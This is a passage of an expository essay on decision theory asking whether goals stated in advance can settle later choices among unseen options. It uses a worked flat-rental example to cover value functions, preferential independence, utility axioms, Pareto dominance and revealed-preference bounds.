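# Whether goals fixed in advance can settle choices among options not yet seen

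## What would it mean for a goal to settle a choice?

A person who wants to rent a flat often writes down what she wants, such as an affordable rent and a short journey to work, before she has viewed any. Some weeks later she knows which flats are available and has to choose one. Governments likewise write specifications for equipment that nobody has yet designed, and travellers describe a holiday to a booking assistant before seeing any hotels. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well among options that differ in several respects, have long asked whether such wishes can settle the later choice. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked it too, and these groups disagree partly because they mean different things by the question.

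Call any advance statement of what a person wants a goal. The renter's note is one. Suppose that these five flats then turn up:

| Flat | Monthly rent (euros) | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | 55 |
| Q | 1000 | 40 |
| R | 1100 | 30 |
| S | 1250 | 20 |
| T | 1500 | 12 |

Each flat is an option, one of the things she can choose. All five were unseen options when she was writing her note. Rent and commuting time are attributes, the features on which she compares the flats. Rent rises and commuting time falls with each row down the table, so of any two flats, the cheaper one has the longer commute.

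Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) give the standard definitions for this situation in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*. Let f_i(x) be the score of option x on attribute i, with higher scores better. Option y dominates option x if f_i(y) ≥ f_i(x) on every attribute and f_i(y) > f_i(x) on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. All five flats are Pareto-optimal among those now on the market, but a sixth flat at 1050 euros and 30 minutes would dominate R even if the renter's wishes stayed the same.

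The choice is often easier than it is in this market. The course slides *Making Decisions* reproduce an example from a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article in which one office, Lombard, has a shorter commute, better customer access, better services and a lower rent than another, Pierpoint, and the same floor area. A tenant can rule out Pierpoint knowing only that a lower rent is better than a higher one, a shorter commute is better than a longer one, and so on. Our renter can't rule out any of her flats this way, so whatever decides between them has to come from her goals.

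### Four forms of goal

Goals differ in how much information they contain. A requirement is a condition an option must meet for her to consider it. If she wrote "at most 1200 euros, at most 45 minutes", Q and R qualify, and her note doesn't help her choose between them. If she wrote "at most 1050 euros, at most 35 minutes", no option qualifies.

A target (also called an aspiration level) is a level she hopes to reach. Missing it counts against a flat but doesn't exclude it. With targets of 1000 euros and 30 minutes, Q misses by 10 minutes and R by 100 euros. She cannot tell from the targets alone which came closer, because she has not said how minutes compare with euros.

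Weights supply that comparison. They are usefully stated as a trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute she would give up for one more unit of another. Suppose she would pay 12 euros a month for each minute off her commute. Then she can add 12 euros to each rent for every minute of commuting and look for the lowest total: R comes to 1460, Q to 1480, S to 1490, P to 1560 and T to 1644. The negatives of these totals form a value function, a rule that gives every possible option a number, higher for options the person prefers. She doesn't need to know her exact rate. Going from Q to R costs 10 euros for each minute saved, and going from R to S costs 15, so any rate between 10 and 15 leads to R, while at exactly 10, Q and R tie.

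A single rate is a rigid instrument, since it makes a minute worth the same on a long commute as on a short one. A full ranking puts every possible combination of rent and commute in order of preference, and the order can have any shape. She might pay dearly to get under half an hour and nothing at all for minutes saved after that. Full rankings are not necessarily long to write down. "The cheaper flat, always; the commute only breaks ties" covers every flat there could ever be. (Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words, and it is the stock example of a ranking that no numerical value function can represent.)

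In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) compared methods of choice by the information each requires. He tried them on three imaginary weapon systems, X, Y and Z, described by range, delivery time, yield, accuracy, vulnerability and flexibility. None dominated another. A list of minimum requirements eliminated Y and left X and Z. Y had by far the quickest delivery but got no credit for it. Raising the accuracy requirement from average to high left only Z. When he weighted all six attributes, Z scored 6.7, X 6.5 and Y 4.6.

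So weights gave a unique winner straight away, which MacCrimmon thought was one reason for their popularity. He was still uneasy about it. To calculate the scores, he first had to turn words such as "high" and "low" into points on a ten-point scale, an assignment he called highly arbitrary. Z's lead over X was only 0.2, so a decision-maker with a slightly different scale could have ended up with X. Weights are decisive because they use extra information, which the person must have and get right.

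### Producing a choice and endorsing it

Any goal, however few options it rules out, leads to a choice once someone adds a tie-break. If the renter's requirements leave both Q and R, she can toss a coin or take the first flat that passes. MacCrimmon discusses taking the first acceptable option as part of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people decide, and points out that the result then depends on the order in which the options come to light. The renter would live in whichever of the two flats the letting agent happened to show her first.

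In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserve "choosing" for cases where the selection "is determined by the differences in one's preferences", as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Picking vs. Choosing*. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no such difference to go on, so she merely picks. Sunstein thinks that picking pervades life and often has an advantage over choosing because it is easier and simpler.

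Picking is harmless if there really is no reason to prefer either option. If the renter's rate is exactly 10 euros a minute, she regards Q and R as equally good and loses nothing by tossing a coin. But if her note allows both flats only because she wrote two short requirements and stopped, the coin may give her the flat she would have ranked lower. *The Concept of Picking*, a philosophical paper on the same distinction, concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and the example of the flats supports this. Tossing a coin would be justified if she had no reason to prefer either flat, but a short note is not evidence that she has none.

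"Settle" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, goals settle a choice if, together with some procedure, they pick out exactly one flat, which is nearly always possible and of little interest. In the strong sense, they settle it if they pick out a flat she would stand by after looking properly at all five, or leave only flats she would call equally good.

A fuller goal does not guarantee that a choice is settled in the strong sense. The rule "the cheaper flat, always" leaves no choice open. It selects P, which saves her 100 euros a month over Q but adds 15 minutes to each journey. She may be content with that, but if a sixth flat appeared at 890 euros and two hours from work, the same rule would require her to take it. Many people who had sincerely written the rule down would then drop it.

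### Could someone else work it out, and is there anything to work out?

Suppose the renter is abroad and a friend, who has the note and the table, must sign the lease for her. On the predictive reading, the question is whether he can name the flat she would take. This reading matters most to anyone who acts on another's behalf.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, state the optimistic answer in general form. When an agent's goals are fully specified in a given environment, so are her actions, except where there are ties, because an observer can work out which action best serves those goals. They wrote about delegation to AI systems, but their breakdown also fits the friend. The person who delegates must identify her goals and convey them, and the delegate must then turn them into actions. The friend may choose the wrong action even when the renter knows what she wants. Korinek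 and Balwit also concede that people can fail to identify their goals, since human goals are often amorphous and people's behaviour may not fit any utility function.

That concession leads to a deeper reading of the question, which is whether there is yet an answer for anyone, including the renter, to work out. Cibulski and Bruckner (2025), in *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design*, contrast what they call the prescriptive view, that people deciding retrieve preferences they already have, with the constructive view, that people shape their preferences as they decide. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the classic reason for taking the constructive view seriously. People often rank the same options differently when asked in ways that ought to be equivalent. If so, Slovic (1995) asks in *The construction of preference*, "how can preferences be defined and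 in what sense do they exist?"

The constructive view comes in degrees, and its milder versions accept that people already have basic values. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, examined surveys that ask people how much they would pay for, say, cleaner water. They held that people have strong feelings and values about such things but no dollar figure in mind, so the survey designer works as an architect of the answer, not an archaeologist uncovering it. Similarly, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people must construct specific preferences from more basic values because nobody can know what they want in all possible situations.

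Much then depends on how tightly the basic values constrain the specific preference. The renter cares about her savings and about being home before her children are asleep. If thinking those concerns through could only lead her to a rate of about 12 euros a minute, an answer exists even though she has never worked it out. If they are compatible with both 8 and 20, she has to make the answer up, and nothing she wrote beforehand could have contained it.

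A choice can be settled on either reading without being settled on the other. An answer may exist that the friend cannot work out because she left something out of the note. A letting agent who has noticed that clients tend to take the last flat he shows them may predict her choice very well without consulting her goals, but his success would not be evidence that her goals had settled anything.

### Three kinds of ambiguous goal

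Suppose the note reads only "cheap, and near work". That is too vague to determine which flat to choose, and the vagueness has at least three possible causes.

She may have a definite wish that she hasn't stated. She has rented in this city before and knows she is willing to pay about 12 euros a minute, but she didn't think to write it down. The remedy is to ask her. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI agents that shop and book travel for simulated users, includes many such wishes. For example, a user who wants running shoes has a shoe size and will give it when the agent asks.

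She may instead hold a wish that she has never examined. If she compared R and S, she would reliably prefer S, even though it costs 50 euros more than the limit she had in mind. But if asked for her limit beforehand, she would sincerely say 1200, which is wrong. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly accept lower-rated ones at less than half the price. The traveller cannot say in advance how much lower, since that depends on which restaurants there are. Comparing concrete options helps in such cases.

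Or the wish may not exist yet. She has never commuted, so she can't tell from the "55" in the table whether 55 minutes on a train would be a daily misery or her only quiet time to read. She needs to ride the train at eight in the morning, or talk to someone who does. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. One draft feels too emotional and the next too distant, and the user needs several more to arrive at something restrained but still revealing. The paper says clarifying questions fail for wishes like this because "there is nothing to surface".

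A small experiment suggests that people need different kinds of help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and consider ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference at once, ask for examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten outright. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations. They differed in the help they needed on every feature except gender, so an adviser cannot decide beforehand which questions to ask directly and which to illustrate with examples. However, the measure of success was lenient, because it counted any preference a participant typed in, whether or not she would have kept to it in a shop.

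It is harder to tell an unexamined wish from an unformed one than to tell either from an unsaid one. With an unexamined or unformed wish, the person starts with "I don't know" or a guess, sees something, and comes away with a view. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that prompts its users with marks on the screen, participants attributed 63% of 169 preferences to seeing a mark and the rest to what was already on their minds. The marks may have uncovered those 63% or created them. The simulations don't resolve this either. Saracay and colleagues speak of constructing preferences, but each of their simulated users starts with a target item in mind, and its features determine every preference the user can come to have. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, and that the assistant would have more influence over what people end up wanting if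 they started with no direction at all.

As a rough check, the renter could ask whether she would reach much the same trade-off regardless of which flat she saw first, S or R, and whether she tried the train in June or January. If so, she probably had the wish before the viewings. If not, whoever plans the viewings partly determines what she wants.

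## When do goals fixed in advance settle choices among unseen options?

Suppose that before the viewings the renter settles on a trade-off rate she would stand by, 11 euros a month for each minute off her commute. Adding 11 euros per minute of commute to each rent gives 1505 for P, 1440 for Q, 1430 for R, 1470 for S and 1632 for T, so she chooses R, which has the lowest total. The day before she signs, a sixth flat, U, comes on the market at 1050 euros and 33 minutes. U costs more than Q and has a longer commute than R, so she can't choose by dominance alone. But U's total is 1050 + 363 = 1413, which is lower than R's, so she should take it. She doesn't have to answer any new questions, and a friend with her note could do the sum for her.

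The strongest case for goals fixed in advance is a complete value function. If it is defined over rent and commute, it assigns a number to every combination of the two, whether or not a flat with that combination exists yet.

The method of "even swaps", by contrast, leads to a choice without producing a value function. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who uses it to choose between five offices. He discards one office that another dominates and one that another very nearly dominates. Then he makes the remaining three alike on one attribute after another. He judges, for example, that having another 8% of his clients nearby would make up for 5 more minutes of commuting. He changes one office's description to include both the longer commute and the better access, and since all three now have the same commute, he can ignore commuting. He continues,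 pricing services and floor space in dollars, until one office dominates the only other one left. If a new office then comes up for rent, he has to answer a new round of questions, while the renter, who has a value function, does not.

### When the attributes can be added up

The renter's formula is a simple additive value function. Such a function gives each attribute its own scale and adds the results:

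v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is an option's level on attribute i, and vᵢ turns that level into points. For the flats, v₁ is minus the rent and v₂ is minus 11 times the commute. A scale may also be curved, for instance if she minds the fiftieth minute of the commute more than the tenth.

Adding points makes sense only if her preferences on some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this mutual preferential independence. Take two options that differ on some group of attributes and are the same on all the rest. If she finds one at least as good as the other, she must still do so when the shared levels change, whatever they change to. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the condition in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, let I be the group, let x and y be two sets of levels on it, and let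 z and z′ be levels on the remaining attributes. Then

if (y, z) ≿ (x, z) for some z, then (y, z′) ≿ (x, z′) for every z′,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". The condition must hold for every possible group I.

In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a violation, a diner wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Her preference between the wines depends on the main course, so no fixed number of points for red wine can be right for both meals.

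Violations can be harder to spot. Suppose the renter adds a third attribute, whether she would travel by car or by train. She would pay 11 euros to avoid a minute of driving but only 4 to avoid a minute on the train, where she can read. R costs 100 euros more than Q and saves her 10 minutes. If she would have to drive from both, she prefers R, because the 10 minutes are worth 110 euros to her. If both are on the train line, she prefers Q, because the 10 minutes are worth only 40. No additive function over rent, minutes and means of travel can represent her preferences, even though she always likes a lower rent and a shorter journey.

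With three or more attributes, independence is very nearly all that an additive function requires. Smith and Dyer trace this theorem to the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* and to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's version there are four side conditions:

- She can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
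- At least three attributes are essential, meaning that each makes a difference to some choice.
- If a flat would be better than Q at one rent and worse than Q at another, some rent in between would make it exactly as good as Q. (This is "restricted solvability", and it must hold for every attribute.)
- However small a step in value she takes as her unit, a finite number of such steps covers the difference between any two levels of an attribute. (This is the "Archimedean" condition.)

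Given these conditions, an additive value function exists if and only if her preferences are independent. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point for each attribute and a common unit.

The rule of always choosing the cheaper flat and using the commute only to break ties violates solvability. It ranks a 30-minute flat above Q at a rent of 1000 euros and below Q at 1001, and no rent in between makes the two equally good. The rule still settles every choice, so a person can settle her choices in advance without having a value function.

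Solvability also fails for attributes with only a few levels, such as the number of bedrooms. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that satisfies independence but has no additive function. They add that no finite list of conditions is enough for every finite set of options. In practice, an analyst can turn the person's answers into linear inequalities and have a computer check whether any additive function fits them.

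The flats have only two attributes, rent and commute, so independence requires only that she prefer a lower rent at any commute and a shorter commute at any rent. An additive function then needs a further condition, which Bouyssou and Pirlot call the Thomsen condition and Smith and Dyer the corresponding tradeoffs condition. Suppose she is indifferent to a rent increase from 1000 to 1110 euros that cuts her commute from 40 minutes to 30, and to one from 1110 to 1220 euros that cuts it from 50 minutes to 40. Under this condition, she must also be indifferent to an increase from 1000 to 1220 euros that cuts it from 50 minutes to 30.

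Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains a closely related condition and gives the example of a house buyer whose preferences would violate it. In a cheap house, the buyer would have money left for parties and would value extra space for them. In an expensive house, the buyer could not afford parties, and extra space would just mean more cleaning. So nobody can assign points to the extra space without knowing the price.

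Failing to be additive does not make a formula impossible. Morton's example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to measure the benefit of treatments. It multiplies length of life by a factor for its quality, because an extension of no length is worth nothing however good the health. A product gives every combination a number just as a sum does. (For lives of more than zero length, taking logarithms even turns the product into a sum that ranks them in the same order.)

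### How few questions it takes

If the renter's rate is constant, one answer fixes her whole function. Curved scales take more answers, and Bouyssou and Pirlot explain how to measure them by analogy with measuring length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Here the rod is the rent increase from 1000 to 1110 euros. An interviewer asks the renter which commute at 1110 euros would be exactly as good as 60 minutes at 1000, and she answers, say, 52. Asked the same question about 52 minutes at 1000, she says 43, and about 43 minutes she says 33. The three steps, from 60 to 52, 52 to 43 and 43 to 33, are worth the same to her because each just makes up for the same rent increase. They grow from 8 to 10 minutes as the commute gets shorter, so she minds a minute more when the commute is long. One of these steps can then serve as the rod for measuring rent.

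The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Six attributes with five levels each make 15,625 possible options, too many to rank one by one. An additive function needs only five values on each of six scales, or 30 in total. Once the analyst has chosen a zero for each scale and a common unit, 23 values remain to be found.

The numbers do have to be the right ones. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who, at a given level of consumption, values a life by its quality times the square root of its length. An analyst asks him which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, and he naturally says 0.6. But the midpoint for an additive function is the quality at which he would give up as many years to get there from 0.2 as to go from there to 1, which is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years, he would give up 40 for either improvement. An analyst who uses 0.6 may rank options wrongly even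 though the person's preferences are independent.

Smith and Dyer think almost nobody does the careful version in practice, because the trade-offs are so hard to judge. Bouyssou and Pirlot are also cautious about their measuring rod, because it relies on exact indifference between imaginary options and a mistake in the first step carries over into many later ones. Most practitioners instead ask directly how big an improvement feels. This assumes that an improvement on one attribute counts for the same amount whatever the levels of the others, an assumption that Smith and Dyer say an analyst should check.

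### From known outcomes to gambles

So far the renter has known what she would get with each flat. Abbas, in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, notes that a value function is enough to rank options in that situation, but that uncertainty calls for a utility function of the kind introduced by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Nahas (1977), in *Preference Modeling of Utility Surfaces*, sets out a standard version of their axioms:

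- The person can rank all gambles, and the ranking is transitive.
- If she prefers gamble A to gamble B, she also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse.

Anyone who satisfies these conditions has a utility for each outcome, and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

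We can give R, the best of the original five flats, a utility of 1 and T, the worst, a utility of 0. The renter says that getting Q for certain is as good as a 98% chance of R and otherwise T, and that S is as good as a 90% chance of R and otherwise T. So Q has a utility of 0.98 and S has 0.90. Now one landlord offers to toss a coin to decide whether she gets Q or S. Another offers her R, but with a 10% risk that the sitting tenant stays and she has to take T. She has never thought about either offer. By the second axiom, she can replace Q and S in the coin toss with the gambles she finds equally good, which makes the coin toss equal to a 94% chance of R. The other offer gives her a 90% chance, so she should accept the coin toss. If she also said what chance of R is as good as P, her answers would settle her choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles over the five flats.

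It would not settle anything about U, because the axioms extend her answers only to new gambles over outcomes she has already assessed. To cover new outcomes, she needs a utility function over the attributes. Nahas built one for this purpose. Mr. Manna, a student about to leave Stanford for home, wanted a 1978 car, but the 1978 models would not go on sale until two months after he left. He asked a friend to choose one and ship it to him. The friend hesitated, not knowing what Manna would want.

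Nahas first separated Manna's requirements, such as four doors and air-conditioning, from twelve attributes on which Manna would compromise. To test whether the attributes were independent, he offered Manna gambles over some of them without mentioning the levels of the others. If Manna asked about those levels, Nahas inferred that the attributes were not independent. He concluded that two measures of acceleration had to be treated together. The finished function needed ten curves, with six to eight points on each, and 25 constants.

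As a check, Manna rated four actual 1977 cars directly, and Nahas compared the ratings with the calculated utilities. The function ranked the cars in the same order as Manna's ratings, except that it swapped the last two. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one buyer and four cars. Nahas also tried a simpler function with 12 constants, which would have saved about two hours of questions, and it ranked the cars in the same order as the full function.

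Analysts have used such functions on much larger problems. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, used a question-and-answer dialogue to obtain a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated. The function was used to compare policies that differed in main fuel and in how much energy they saved.

### What has to be true

The renter can rely on her formula for a flat she has never seen if all of the following hold:

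- The attributes are complete. Any two flats with the same rent and commute must be equally good to her, so nothing else about a flat can matter, including things she hasn't thought of yet.
- Her preferences have the structure that the formula assumes. For a sum, that means independence and, with two attributes, the Thomsen condition.
- Her trade-off rates hold over the new flat's range of rents and commutes.
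- Her preference between two flats doesn't depend on which others are available. U may replace R as her first choice, but its arrival must not make her prefer Q to R, and whether people are really like this is a matter for experiment.
- She has the same preferences when the flat turns up as when she wrote the note, and she can find out its rent and commute.

Together, these conditions are sufficient. Some are more demanding than they look, especially the one about trade-off rates. A single rate in euros is correct only if the amount she would pay for a shorter commute doesn't depend on how high the rent already is. Smith and Dyer discuss the same assumption using a doctor who compares job offers by salary, prestige and city. The doctor might be willing to give up more salary to live in San Francisco if she earned more, and then no fixed dollar value for the city would be correct.

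The formula may also be unreliable for journeys outside the range the renter considered when she set it. A flat at 400 euros and 90 minutes comes to 1390, so by the formula she should prefer it to U. If she arrived at 11 euros a minute by thinking about journeys of less than an hour, she has little reason to trust that result.

### Does one function fit everywhere?

Sakawa (1980) generalized this worry in *Interactive Multiobjective Decision Making by the Sequential Proxy Optimization Technique*. He argued that the assumptions behind a global preference function are reasonable locally but very restrictive when applied everywhere, and that they may force a person into a function that doesn't represent her preferences. For example, one standard form, a sum of logarithms, measures each attribute by its distance from a fixed worst level. Two equally good options must then remain equally good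 when all these distances double or shrink to a tenth. A person might accept that for small changes, but it is a strong assumption to make for all of them.

Sakawa therefore used such functions only as temporary stand-ins. His method collects the person's trade-off rates near the current option, fits a function to them, uses it to find a better option and then repeats these steps. With n attributes, 2n − 1 answers are normally enough to fit each function, so each round needs few questions, but the person must be there to answer them.

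A mathematical result weakens the objection, but less than it first appears to. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, discusses when additive functions that each hold in a small region join into one that holds everywhere. They do if preferences are continuous, cover all combinations of levels, and always favor more of each attribute. They can fail to join if some combinations are excluded, as Wakker shows with a counterexample built from three adjoining blocks of options. The joining result applies to preferences that are exactly additive in each region, whereas Sakawa's local functions are approximations. Even when a global function exists, the renter still has to answer questions about 90-minute commutes to find out what her scale looks like there.

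A more practical reply from decision analysts is to change the attributes. Keeney's (1981) *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives* recommends finding out why preferences on one attribute depend on another, then splitting or transforming the attributes to reduce the dependence. This works well for the renter who can read on the train. She can replace minutes and means of travel with minutes spent driving, charged at 11 euros, and minutes spent on the train, charged at 4. An additive function then fits her preferences, which haven't changed. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors think failures of independence are almost always due to badly chosen attributes. That may be too optimistic, since the analyst has to discover a dependence before removing it, and the option that would reveal it may not have turned up yet.

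The other part of the reply is that a value function doesn't have to fit everywhere. *Practical Value Models* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2012) argues for models that suit a particular decision and purpose, with simplifications and approximations where appropriate. The renter needs a function that works for flats she might actually rent, and a constant rate may be good enough for those. I think this answers Sakawa for many everyday choices, but it gives up the claim to cover every describable option. Someone has to judge beforehand how far the unseen options will range. For instance, Nahas drew Manna's curve for brakes over stopping distances from 170 to 220 feet. The friend could read off the value of any car in that range, but for one that needed 250 feet he would have had to guess how the curve continued.

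## How much do incomplete goals leave open?

Few people have a complete value function ready. Suppose the renter has written only that she prefers a lower rent and a shorter commute. Her note ranks one flat above another only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Every other pair is left unranked. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one without contradicting it. His proof ranks one undecided pair at a time, and it works whichever option is ranked higher.

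Her note leaves Q and R unranked. If we add the judgement that R is better, transitivity requires R and every flat above it to rank above Q and every flat below it. This could contradict the note only if she had already ranked some flat B from the lower group above some flat A from the upper group. But then Q would be at least as high as B, B would be above A, and A would be at least as high as R, so she would already have ranked Q above R, which she hadn't. Adding the judgement therefore doesn't contradict her note, and by the same reasoning neither does adding the opposite one. Repeating this step completes the ranking if there are finitely many flats, but for infinitely many the proof needs Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice.

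So a renter who prefers R and a renter who prefers Q could both have written this note in good faith. The friend who has to sign the lease can't tell from the note which flat to choose, however carefully he reads it.

None of the original five flats dominates another, so all 120 ways of ordering them are compatible with the note. Assuming that her value function is additive rules out none of these orderings. Going down the table, the points for rent must fall and the points for commuting must rise, but any five numbers are the sum of a falling series and a rising one. Assuming a constant trade-off rate is far more restrictive. As the rate rises from zero, the ranking changes only at the nine rates where flats tie, which leaves ten possible rankings without ties. Each flat still comes first in at least one of them.

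### How many options escape dominance

How much unranked pairs matter depends on how common they are. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Using a Set of Additive Value Functions*, remark that such pairs are usually the most frequent case. A simple random model shows how quickly they come to outnumber ranked pairs.

Imagine n options whose scores on k attributes are all independent, with no ties. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a recurrence for the probability p(k, n) that a particular option is Pareto-optimal:

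p(1, n) = 1/n

p(k, n) = [p(k−1, 1) + p(k−1, 2) + … + p(k−1, n)] / n

To see why it holds, line up 100 flats from cheapest to dearest. Only a cheaper flat can dominate the flat in position u. So that flat is Pareto-optimal if none of the u − 1 cheaper ones matches or beats it on all the other attributes, which has probability p(k−1, u). A flat is equally likely to be in any position, hence the average. If the only other attribute is the commute, the flat in position u must have the shortest commute of the first u, and the chance of that is 1/u. The expected number of Pareto-optimal flats is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Multiplying p(k, 100) by 100 gives the averages for longer lists of attributes:

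| Attributes | Pareto-optimal options among 100, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

The number of Pareto-optimal flats depends much less on the size of the market than on the number of attributes listed. For a fixed number of attributes d and a large number of options n, the expected number of Pareto-optimal options is close to (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, a formula that Ilienko and Jin (2026) take as their starting point in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. With two attributes, a million flats would include only about 14 Pareto-optimal ones. Ilienko and Jin then calculate the number of attributes at which dominance stops ruling anything out, which is about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of n. For 100 options that is 13 attributes, at which point dominance eliminates about one option. So a renter who lists everything she cares about can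 rule out fewer flats by dominance than one who lists only rent and commute.

Real attributes are not independent. Landlords charge more for flats near the centre, for example, so low rent conflicts with a central location. This kind of conflict leaves even more options undominated. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) covers options drawn evenly from a triangle, where a high score on one attribute limits the score on the other. It counts the options that no earlier arrival dominates, which is the relevant number for someone watching a market. By its formula, about 30 out of 100 options qualify, compared with about 14 if the two attributes were independent. The number is as high as 14 even then because time of arrival acts as a third attribute. When attributes go together, as size and number of bedrooms do, dominance rules out more options.

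### What two comparisons settle

Now suppose the renter prefers R to Q and Q to S, and her trade-off rate is constant, though she doesn't know what it is. Q and R tie at 10 euros a minute, so her rate must be higher than that. S costs 250 euros more than Q and saves 20 minutes, so her rate must be below 12.5. No two of the five flats tie at any rate between 10 and 12.5, so these two preferences leave only one of the ten rankings: R, Q, S, P, T.

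Then two more flats come on the market, V at 1300 euros and 15 minutes and W at 1220 euros and 20 minutes. V costs 200 euros more than R and saves 15 minutes, so it is better than R only if her rate is above 13.3. Her answers already rule out a rate that high, so she can turn V down without narrowing her rate further. W costs 120 euros more than R and saves 10 minutes, so it is better than R only if her rate is above 12. Her answers were enough to rank every flat she had seen, but they leave open whether her rate is above 12, so they don't settle the choice between R and W.

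If her rate is just above 10, R is better by the equivalent of almost 20 euros a month. If it is just below 12.5, W is better by almost 5. Keeping R would lose her the equivalent of less than 5 euros a month at worst, so she may decide that another round of questions isn't worth the trouble.

Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed this kind of reasoning into a general method, robust ordinal regression. Instead of choosing one value function that fits a person's answers, the analyst keeps all of them. Figueira and colleagues define two relations on this basis:

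- Option a is *necessarily* at least as good as b if it scores at least as high as b on every value function that fits the answers.
- Option a is *possibly* at least as good as b if it does so on at least one of them.

R is necessarily better than V, while R and W are each possibly better than the other. Before the person has answered any questions, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each informative answer rules out some value functions, so more preferences become necessary, fewer remain possible, and the two relations converge.

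To check whether a is necessarily at least as good as b, an analyst takes the linear inequalities that express the person's answers, adds the requirement that b's value exceed a's by a margin ε, and has a computer find the largest possible ε. If that ε is not positive, no value function that fits the answers ranks b above a, so a is necessarily at least as good as b.

The method assumes an additive function but not a constant rate, and this changes the conclusion about V. The renter hasn't said anything that limits how much she might value cutting the time from 20 minutes to 15, so if her scales can be curved, V is possibly better than R. R would still be better than a flat at 1260 euros and 22 minutes, because S dominates that flat and she prefers R to S. Most of what her two comparisons seemed to settle therefore depended on assuming a constant rate. A preference is "necessary" only relative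 to the value functions the analyst considers.

Sometimes the answers show that an assumption is wrong. If she also said that she preferred P to S, her rate would have to be below 10, and no constant rate would fit all her answers. Figueira and colleagues list three remedies: allow the scales more bends, ask her to reconsider her answers, or accept a function that reproduces them only approximately.

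It also matters which options she compares. The identification theorem in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that the differences between the compared options span every attribute. If she only compares two-bedroom flats, she can answer any number of questions without revealing how much a third bedroom is worth to her.

### Bounds on what people will buy

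Economists face the same problem when they try to predict purchases at new prices from purchases at old ones. For example, a customer might spend a weekly budget on coffee and tea and always want more of both.

| Week | Price of coffee (euros) | Price of tea (euros) | Budget (euros) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 coffees, 4 teas |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 4 coffees, 8 teas |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 | ? |

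In week 3 she could buy either of her earlier baskets, since each would cost exactly 16 euros, so whatever she buys must be at least as good to her as both. Suppose she bought 7 coffees and 2 teas. That basket would have cost 9 euros in week 1, when she had 10, so she would have passed up a basket at least as good as the one she took, with a euro left over to improve it. The same argument rules out any other number of coffees above 6. It also rules out fewer than 4, since 3 coffees and 10 teas, for example, would have cost 19 euros in week 2, when she had 20. So she will buy between 4 and 6 coffees, whereas her budget alone would allow anything from none to 8.

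In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat established when a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximizing some utility function. The test treats each basket a customer buys as at least as good for her as any other she could have afforded at the time, and strictly better than any that would have cost less. Her purchases are consistent unless these comparisons form a circle that includes at least one strict preference. Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) showed how to use such conditions to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula. The forecast for week 3 is the set of baskets she could add to her record without creating such a circle.

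Bounds like these are much tighter for prices between those already observed than for prices outside them. If coffee went up to 4 euros and her budget to 24, her record would imply only that she buys between 0 and 4 coffees. In the original example, the bounds are also as tight as possible because both earlier baskets cost exactly the new budget. This rarely happens in real records. *Best nonparametric bounds on demand responses* deals with this by combining the inequalities with estimates of how purchases change with income.

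### Inferring goals from behaviour

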